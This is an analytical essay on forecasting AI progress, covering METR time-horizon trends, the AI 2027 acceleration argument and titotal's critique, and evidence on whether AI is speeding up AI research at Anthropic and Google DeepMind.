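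Horizons have grown about tenfold a year since early 2025, so their growth no longer tracks growth in compute as it did historically. This departure is temporary if reinforcement learning gave a burst of growth. If it instead moved horizons to a faster steady rate, the old relation no longer holds, and we should be less sure that slower compute growth would slow horizon growth as it would have before.

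### Which kinds of work sped up

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. If it caused the speed-up, the speed-up should appear mainly on checkable work. Epoch AI found its breaks on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, but it did not compare them with a measure made up of hard-to-check work.

METR's cross-domain study of July 2025 covered a wider range of tasks. It used nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long each task takes a person. Where scores were available for separate groups of tasks, METR fitted its usual success curve. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success rates fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, the horizons estimated with this shortcut were usually within 25% of those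 from the full method.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | about 20 months |

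Time horizons therefore also grew fast outside METR's software tasks. But a program can check the answers in most of the fast-growing domains, and METR warns that benchmark tasks in general are easy to score and so easy to improve on with RL. Growth was slow in self-driving, which is a poor comparison because the software is not a language model and the study used a different method for it. The study also doesn't compare recent growth rates with those from before reasoning models, so it can't show which domains sped up.

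Its results for computer use are a reason for caution about the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Models were about two years behind on computer use but were improving about as fast there as in other areas, so a large gap in ability at one date doesn't imply slow growth.

In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. RL should help least with these kinds of work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the results. They are consistent with the RL explanation, but tests run only once can't show a growth rate, and models might have been much further behind in 2024.

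Even in software, an agent's measured performance depends on how its work is scored, because code can pass every automatic test and still be something a maintainer would reject. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

Internal company data provide some evidence on growth rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the Epoch index with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

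This is closer to what the RL explanation predicts than anything in the judgement tasks, because it concerns a rate. But it covers only four months, and the METR horizons are extrapolated from another index. Staff also choose which work to give an AI, and they may give it harder and vaguer jobs as the models improve, which would keep the measured horizon lower than it would otherwise be. If Naam is right, METR's chart could stay on its fast trend for years while horizons on ordinary research work grow at a rate much closer to the old one.

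### How the forecasts have done

Several of these people made forecasts that can now be at least partly checked against the reported horizon of GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours. The next table gives the horizon that each forecast implies for late September 2026. The figure for the February post is based on the assumption that the growth rate fell evenly through 2026, from a doubling time of 3.5 months to one of seven months. The figures for Cotra's forecasts are based on the assumption of steady growth from the record at the time to her year-end figure.

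| Forecast | Expected | Implied horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Doubling every 170 days or so for about two years | 19 h |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 h at the end of 2026 | 17 h |
| Forum post, February 2026 | Slowdown in 2026, old rate in 2027 | 28 h |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 h at the end of 2026 | at least 54 h |

The median of Cotra's January forecast implies a doubling time of about six months, close to what the simple model gives for growth after the RL scale-up. Cotra dropped the forecast less than two months later, finding it implausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. By then, of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that Cotra counted as taking people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

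The March guess may turn out somewhat high. Doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in late September would bring the record to between 70 and 80 hours by the end of December. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the measurements. Cotra also doubted that METR could build tasks to measure horizons that long.

The February forecast is harder to judge. It implied 28 hours, which is within METR's usual margin of error of the reported 40. According to Faisal's account of the November update, growth has continued at its fast pace, so the slowdown expected for 2026 has not appeared. But the forecast didn't expect a full return to the old rate until 2027. The difference will be clear by the end of that year, when doubling every 3.6 months would bring the record to roughly 700 hours and doubling every seven months would bring it to about 180.

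The simplest version of the compute-share argument has been less accurate, because it puts the slowdown earlier. If RL was close to its limit when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the doubling time should then have risen to about 5.9 months, and the record would have been about 18 hours by late September 2026. The reported figure is more than twice that. Horizons doubled about every 2.9 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, and about every 3.9 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Growth may have slowed somewhat, but much less than the argument requires.

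A defender can reply that pretraining took over from RL as a source of progress. Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen between four and ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of ability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. One possibility is that RL's contribution shrank in 2026 as pretraining's grew, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The RL burst would then be over even though the chart doesn't show it. 机器之心 reports that the latest unreleased Anthropic model also has a considerably lower pretraining loss than its predecessors, along with a clear gain in ability.

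On this reply, the claim about RL can still be true, but it no longer supports the forecast of a slowdown. If a new source of growth arrived within months of the old one fading, a forecaster can't infer a slowdown just because one method has run out. They would also have to argue that the replacement will run out and that nothing will follow it.

The version in which growth stays steady at the faster rate has predicted the past year better. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the unreleased model scores 186.3 on AECI, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A commenter there calculated that this is almost exactly on the recent trend. Two or three temporary sources of growth would also produce steady growth for a while if they overlapped, so a year of it only modestly supports the idea that returns have permanently improved. It is stronger evidence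 against a return to the old rate in 2026, which most of the forecasts based on RL's limits had predicted or come close to predicting.

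## The argument that longer horizons come ever more easily

Growth in time horizons could also accelerate even if the skill of AI systems improves at a steady rate. Long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, breaking a job into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An agent that has these skills for week-long tasks may already have most of what month-long tasks require. If so, each doubling of the horizon takes less additional skill than the one before, so the doublings come faster. This would not require a new training method or AI speeding up research.

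Many people expect that longer horizons will eventually come ever more easily, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The fullest statement of the argument is in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which defends the forecast behind AI 2027, the group's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In one section, the forecaster Eli Lifland divides skills into specialised knowledge and "long-horizon agency". He argues that going from a one-minute to a two-minute horizon mostly takes knowledge, because such short tasks have few steps, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 would mostly take agency, because the same loop of planning, attempting, checking and revising repeats many times. Lifland expects agency to improve more suddenly, since tasks that depend on it draw on similar skills,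 whereas knowledge of one subject often helps little with another.

### From skill to horizon

Suppose an AI's ability rises by one point every month. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points it takes to double the horizon from different starting lengths.

| Horizon grows from | Ability needed per doubling | Time for the three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 hours | 4 points | 12 months |
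| 8 to 64 hours | 3 points | 9 months |
| 64 to 512 hours | 2 points | 6 months |
| 512 to 4,096 hours | 1 point | 3 months |

Ability rises in a straight line for 30 months, but the doubling time of the horizon falls from four months to one. If every doubling had required four points of ability, the horizon would have reached about 180 hours instead of 4,096.

A simple model of error correction shows how longer horizons might become easier to achieve. In the model, an agent makes an average of one potentially fatal mistake per hour of work and repairs a share c of these mistakes. Its chance of finishing a t-hour task with no unrepaired mistake is e^(−(1 − c)t), so its 50% horizon is 0.69/(1 − c) hours. Raising c from 50% to 60% lengthens the horizon only from 1.4 hours to 1.7, but raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the horizon, from 3.5 hours to 6.9.

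The acceleration in this model depends on how skill improves. If c rises by ten percentage points each year, horizons grow faster than exponentially. If the share of mistakes that the agent misses instead halves each year, the horizon doubles each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The second assumption seems at least as natural, because the last few errors are usually the hardest to catch. So showing that general skills matter for long tasks isn't enough to establish acceleration, which also depends on how quickly those skills improve as they approach perfection. There is little direct evidence about that.

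Nguyen and Fithian's nearly straight line shows no sign that doublings get easier above 30 minutes, but it ends at 30 hours, well short of the range from weeks to years.

Critics also dispute the premise that skill at week-long tasks carries over to much longer ones. A reader of Todd pointed out that a junior software developer who can complete multiweek tasks alone isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a project of a million lines over several years. titotal argues that an amateur can do many one-week jobs by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience, and far fewer examples of such jobs exist for a model to learn from. In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic conceded that growth could slow if each new horizon required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

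These objections are good, but they don't show that doublings get harder. A senior developer's advantage may be mostly knowledge that a model could already have. A reader of the forum version, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, asked how the forecasters knew that tasks of more than 12 hours, or more than 48, don't need new kinds of internal representation. Horizons have since reached about 40 hours without an obvious slowdown, which is some evidence against a barrier at 12 hours.

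### The argument from infinite horizons

Lifland also argues that an AI much better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite 80% horizon, because it would succeed more than 80% of the time however long the task. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing and research, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before then.

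This argument depends on defining a task's length by the time people need, as METR does, rather than by an absolute measure of difficulty. An AI might be able to do every task that people can do, even though no AI could do every conceivable task. AI Futures Project illustrates this with human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who could make a hundred attempts in the time allowed for one. If they could recognise a success, each attempt would need only about a 1.6% chance of succeeding for their overall success rate to exceed 80%. Lifland still gives some weight to the possibility that success rates eventually fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would keep the horizon finite.

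Even if the argument is right, it does not establish when doubling times would start to shorten. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI surpasses people at everything. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable but thinks the change is more likely to become noticeable earlier. The argument gave little reason to expect a shorter doubling time in 2025 and 2026, when horizons were still measured in hours.

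### How AI 2027 built the idea in

The AI 2027 timelines forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI better than its best engineer at any coding task and much faster and cheaper. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In their accelerating scenario, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Lifland gave this scenario a 45% probability and steady exponential growth 45%, while Jurkovic gave them 40% and 50%. Both left 10% for growth that slows down.

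Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's scale, or about 20,000 working hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings, which would take just over six years at a steady 4.5 months each but about three years on the accelerating path. The forecast's assumption that AI would speed up research shortened both times.

In May 2025, Lifland changed the model so that acceleration became more likely as horizons lengthened. After the change, only a quarter of its simulated futures accelerated from the beginning. The revised model follows the argument more closely, since general skills should matter more for longer tasks.

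The successor, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), relates time horizons to effective compute instead of to dates. Effective compute is the amount of computing needed to train an equally capable model with the methods of a fixed reference year, so it rises with better methods as well as with more chips. In the model, each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, 8% smaller by the median estimate. If effective compute grows steadily, each doubling also takes 8% less time than the last. But a slowdown in chips or research could cancel this effect, and horizons would then not accelerate over time.

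The shape of the curve still matters a great deal in the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found that a plain exponential would delay the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034, if nothing else changed. But with the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the plain exponential gave 2030, so most of the delay disappears if that pace continues.

### titotal's critique

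titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the forecast gave a great deal of probability to one particular curve without good reason. The forecasters never explained why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time. They also entered the 10% as a fixed number with no uncertainty, although few other numbers in the model had as much influence on the result. It implies, for instance, that going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon is about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal wanted a measurement to support claims like this.

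The forecasters largely conceded the point about the curve. They had spent little time comparing functions and had picked a simple one. The May update added uncertainty about the 10%. But they still defended the idea of acceleration, and AI Futures Project thinks 45% was too low.

Lifland also tried to check the number by estimating how hard doublings are at different lengths, without first working out what the estimates would imply for the curve. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the one before. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30% less. A doubling at weeks would then take about two-thirds as much progress as one at hours, and a doubling at years only about a seventh as much as one at weeks, so most of the acceleration would come after horizons reach several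 weeks. These estimates are one person's intuitions about programming. Lifland doesn't consider them strong evidence, and they aren't the measurement titotal asked for.

titotal's complaint that the starting horizon hardly matters also held for the full model. When a Reddit user lowered it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder.

AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. If the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then the one that starts ten doublings lower, at about one second, should take 12.9 months. The reply is logically sound, and it makes the curve testable because it implies how fast horizons should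 have grown when they were short.

The accelerating curve, extended backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of one hour, gives 3.8 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023, close to the measured 3.5. For GPT-2 in February 2019 it gives about 7 seconds, while the measured horizon is 2 seconds. But for GPT-4o in May 2024 it gives 17 minutes, well above METR's estimate of 5 minutes and outside its interval of 3 to 10. Horizons barely rose for more than a year after GPT-4 and then grew very fast, which looks more like a change in 2024 than a gradual acceleration.

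### The forecast against later results

GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, in August 2025, was almost exactly on the accelerating path, though some observers took it as evidence against that path. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the same suite was 59 minutes. If the first doubling from there takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2 hours 17 minutes on GPT-5's release date. With a steady 4.5-month doubling, it reaches 2 hours 15 minutes. Less than six months after the starting point, the two paths were still too close for any measurement to separate.

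The misunderstanding may have come partly from a graph. AI Futures Project had published a curve meant to show each doubling taking 15% less time than the last, compared with 10% in the model. But a coding error applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead, which made the curve rise too fast in 2025. titotal had complained that the graph didn't come from the model, and the forecasters agreed that they should have used a real model run or labelled the graph more clearly. GPT-5 could therefore fall short of the published graph and still match the forecast.

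The next table compares the three paths with later measurements. All start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon on TH1.1 and leave out any research speed-up. The 3.6-month path uses METR's November 2026 estimate, so, unlike the other two, it benefits from hindsight.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 4.5 months, shrinking 10% per doubling | Steady 4.5 months | Steady 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
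| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 h 19 min | 2 h 18 min | 2 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 4 h 19 min | 3 h 59 min | 5 h 37 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 h | 7 h | 6 h | 9 h |
| GPT-6 Astra, about September 2026 | about 40 h | 37 h | 19 h | 39 h |

The accelerating path in the April 2025 forecast has held up well. It was too low for the first three models but very close for GPT-6 Astra, while the forecast's steady path reached only half of Astra's reported horizon. But a steady doubling time of 3.6 months fits at least as well throughout, and METR's intervals for the first three models include all three paths. The forecasters may have been right about the horizon in late 2026 because they expected acceleration, or because they started with too slow a doubling time and the acceleration made up for it.

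Individual results changed people's minds more than they should have. On the original suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of only 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reported that Kokotajlo thought a return to the seven-month trend was likely. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, then reached about 4 hours 50 minutes on that suite, above the accelerating path's figure of about 4 hours 15 minutes.

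The forecast was for 80% horizons, and the record on those is less clear. The accelerating path gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes for February 2026, but Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's at about an hour. In December 2025 the forecasters also judged that 80% horizons were growing more slowly than they had predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was more favourable, finding that 80% horizons were growing at 1.04 times the speed expected in a central run of the model.

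The forecasters now rely less on horizons. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5, partly because new models had continued the fast trend since 2024. By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because people disagreed sharply about how much horizons should accelerate. It also estimated that events overall were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027.

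### Does the rate depend on horizon length or on date?

If general skills drive acceleration, the doubling time should depend on how long the horizon already is, so a developer whose models reach a one-hour horizon a year later than the leader's would repeat the leader's earlier doubling times. If a new training method caused the speed-up, a developer's models should improve at the faster rate as soon as it adopts the method, whatever their horizon is at the time.

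The speed-up of 2024 fits the second pattern better. It began when the best models had horizons of minutes, while the argument from general skills is about tasks that take weeks or longer. Lifland himself guessed that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. It would be odd for an effect that depends on long-range planning to double the growth rate at horizons of only minutes.

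The size of the change is also hard to explain this way. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6 only after more than six doublings, or about an eightyfold rise in the horizon. Starting from GPT-4o's 5 minutes, horizons would have to reach six or seven hours before they grew at the faster rate. They were already growing that fast well before they were that long. In AXRP's *47*, a podcast episode recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein recalled that the first version of METR's graph, made in December 2024 from that year's models, already had a four-month doubling time. Rein guessed, with low confidence, that growth had moved to that rate and was still exponential.

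In AI Futures Project's December 2025 account of its model, Kokotajlo leaned against reading the recent speed-up as the start of this kind of acceleration, because it also appeared on benchmarks where nobody expected faster-than-exponential growth, and because the scaling of RL was a plausible alternative cause. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, which rose in step with METR's log horizons, are also evidence against that reading. Under this argument, horizons accelerate while ability rises steadily, but ability itself sped up in 2024.

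METR's comparison of domains gives another, rougher test. Suppose that in every domain the doubling time depended only on horizon length, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Horizons for computer use, which are much shorter than those for software, should then have taken nearly twice as long to double. They took about the same time. A defender of the argument can reply that poor vision was holding the models back on computer-use tasks, so their short horizons there were weak evidence of how well they could plan. Rein also noted that models were relatively weak at tasks that aren't purely text, and found the gap puzzling.

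The doubling time hasn't clearly shortened since the 2024 change. On the accelerating path, it should have averaged about 4.5 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 3.4 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The measured figures are 2.9 and 3.9 months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is too uncertain to rule out mild acceleration, but these figures are not evidence for it.

RL could have raised the growth rate in 2024, and general skills could still raise it again once horizons reach several weeks. The best models reached horizons of a working week only in autumn 2026, so the results so far count against an acceleration that was already strong at minutes or hours, but provide very little evidence about one that begins at weeks or months.

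## Whether AI's help with AI research keeps the rate rising

Horizons could also accelerate because AI helps with the research that produces better models. AI companies already use agents to write code and run experiments, so a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, and that model may help even more. Whether this loop keeps raising the growth rate depends on whether the extra help from each improvement outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one.

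### A simple model of research feedback

A basic growth model shows the possibilities. Let S be the quality of AI methods, meaning how much ability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing. Let L be research labour and C the computing available for experiments. All three start at 1, and

g = √(L × C) / S

where g is the number of times S doubles per year. The square root gives labour and computing equal importance, so quadrupling only one of them doubles the speed of research. Dividing by S represents the growing difficulty of new ideas, since each doubling of S halves the speed that the same effort can achieve.

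Suppose hiring and chip purchases double the combined effort, √(L × C), every year. S then also doubles every year, because the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and g stays at 1. The table uses invented numbers to show how g changes if AI adds to labour in four different ways.

| AI's addition to labour | g at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
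| One fourfold boost | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.07 | Back to 1 |
| A further fourfold rise every year | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.97 | Steady at 2 |
| Doubles whenever S doubles | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 | Steady at 2 |
| Quadruples whenever S doubles | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | Keeps rising |

The single boost speeds up growth temporarily. Researchers get through the easier ideas sooner, and growth then returns to its old rate, with S twice as high as it would have been. If AI's contribution instead grows fourfold every year, growth rises to a faster steady rate.

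The last two rows both contain a feedback loop, but growth keeps accelerating in only one of them. If labour doubles each time S doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 1.41 while difficulty doubles, so the loop raises the growth rate only up to a limit. If labour quadruples, effort doubles along with difficulty, and the ordinary growth in staff and chips then makes research faster every year. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is therefore compatible with a burst, a step change or sustained acceleration.

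### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The first serious argument about whether this had begun came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, and Opus 4.6 scored about 153, according to values taken from Anthropic's chart in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

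Anthropic's estimates of the change in slope depended heavily on where the new trend started. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The second estimate rests mostly on one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used that estimate to calculate a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It then projected that horizons would pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026 if they kept doubling every month, but called this unlikely and said Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. That looks right, since the best reported horizon for the autumn is about 40 hours.

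Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. Todd found it less plausible that the jump came from general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or from AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

The case for the last explanation relied on an informal Slack poll, in which 130 technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt took this to mean that AI helped as much as if everyone did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, which he considered very unlikely. According to Todd, Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6, which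 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Even a real fourfold boost to labour would not have quadrupled the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt estimated that progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic expected a much smaller speedup, and thought that doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold boost, roughly ten times what it had observed. It also interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview's gains and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The poll result for Mythos couldn't explain how staff built the model, because they had used older models to help build it.

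Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index, despite its jump on AECI. One of Todd's readers pointed out that the Epoch-style estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it wasn't an independent check. Better evidence against a new trend came nine days later, when Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend line. A one-time jump was a better guess than a new trend, given what people knew that spring.

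### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, METR had much more evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

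The assessment, published on 5 November, estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on AECI since October 2025, which has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons from METR. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the first reason is correct, the acceleration is smaller than it appears.

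METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's progress without that help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because human discoveries could have started the acceleration and AI could have become the main cause later. It also means there are only a few months of data on growth driven mainly by AI.

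Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the attribution. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the unredacted evidence favors explanations other than AI. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, dprkay counted one who named hiring as the biggest factor and another who put it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it did not involve AI.

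Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's internal view was close to METR's. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

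The result surprised people who had followed the question closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's published estimates had risen from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7 for a later model.

A jump at Mythos can still account for part of the change. When dprkay allowed for a jump and assumed that researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from the model, the later slope was 1.69 times the earlier one. Anthropic's smaller Opus models had been gaining 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. That difference can't last long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which would be another temporary source of growth.

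### From doubled progress to a tenfold boost

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses three steps to work out how much. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to estimate how much more methods must contribute. A model's ability depends on methods and training compute, and METR found no faster growth in compute, so better methods must account for all the extra progress. If methods used to supply half of each year's progress, they must supply three times as much to double the total (1.5 units instead of 0.5). If they used to supply two-thirds, they must supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's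 share of it.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for discovering methods, as in the model above. Under that assumption, labour must rise fourfold to ninefold, the square of the required speed-up.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner, so a fixed boost to labour speeds up progress less over time. In the simple model, AI's contribution to labour must quadruple each year to keep progress at twice its old rate, so a fourfold boost must grow to tenfold after about eight months. Cotra's estimate of the boost needed today is also about tenfold, meaning that researchers do everything ten times faster. This is more valuable than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

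The arithmetic is sound but very sensitive to METR's estimate. If methods previously supplied half of progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, a 1.3-fold speed-up requires labour to rise only 2.6-fold at the start, while a threefold speed-up requires a 25-fold rise.

Kwa (2026) calculates from the other direction and gets a smaller boost. It starts from Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026, when each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and other work did not speed up, standard economic assumptions imply that total output rose by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. This estimate depends surprisingly little on how easily coding can replace other work. If coding can't easily replace it, researchers must be coding very fast to produce so much code, which leaves them more time for everything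 else. If it can, they must have moved most of their time into coding, so each hour of coding has sped up less.

Kwa lowered the central estimate to about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same job. Under a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55, a 2.5-fold boost makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's figure covers only help with code and is some months older than Cotra's, so the two don't contradict each other, though the gap between 2.5 and 10 is large.

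Cotra supports the higher number mainly with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold boost from internal models. The reported boost was about twofold in February and fourfold in the spring, so it has grown sixfold in nine months. In the simple model, the boost would need to grow less than threefold to hold progress at twice the old rate for nine months. Taken literally, the staff reports therefore suggest that research will keep accelerating, but they are poor evidence. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

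Cotra's naive extrapolation is that, if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year. Better models would speed up researchers further, and faster research would bring better models sooner. This requires something like the last row of the table, in which labour rises steeply enough with ability to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The rows that level off at 2 would also eventually produce a doubled rate over one year.

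*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into the same parts: how much labour better models add, how much research effort the added labour produces, and how much that effort improves ability. The loop accelerates on its own only if the three effects combined are strong enough.

Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence on the first part, because a moderate gain in ability brought a large increase in labour. On the second, it counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. But the shortage could still start to matter later, which Davidson always considered more plausible, and some new methods may work only at larger scales of training. Davidson concludes that sustained acceleration has become more likely but could still go either way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that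 METR itself found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Companies also have to pay for AI labour. dprkay notes that the OpenAI researchers who use AI most were spending about $7,500 a day on it by mid-August, roughly double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks spending can double only a few more times. Cheaper models would help, but researchers can't keep increasing the boost to labour for long just by using more AI.

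### Google DeepMind's contrary report

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for Google DeepMind's model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon itself scored above trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

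Even if AI writes most of the code, research may not speed up much. If coding takes half of researchers' time and extra coding can't replace their other work, even instant coding would only double their output. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, that doubling would speed research up by a factor of less than 1.5.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded more optimistic a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). This may reflect a real change since October. But if ideas are getting harder to find, AI can contribute a great deal to progress while only keeping the growth rate steady. Faster releases also don't necessarily mean faster growth in ability.

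The October report is fairly good evidence that AI had not yet accelerated progress across the whole industry. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose researchers may use AI more heavily or have better internal models for AI research.

### Why public horizons have not doubled their pace

Linear growth in AECI has so far corresponded roughly to steady exponential growth in time horizons. If that relationship still holds and Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, its models' time horizons should be growing much faster too. But the doubling time in Kinniment and colleagues' November update, 3.6 months, is close to the doubling time before the supposed acceleration.

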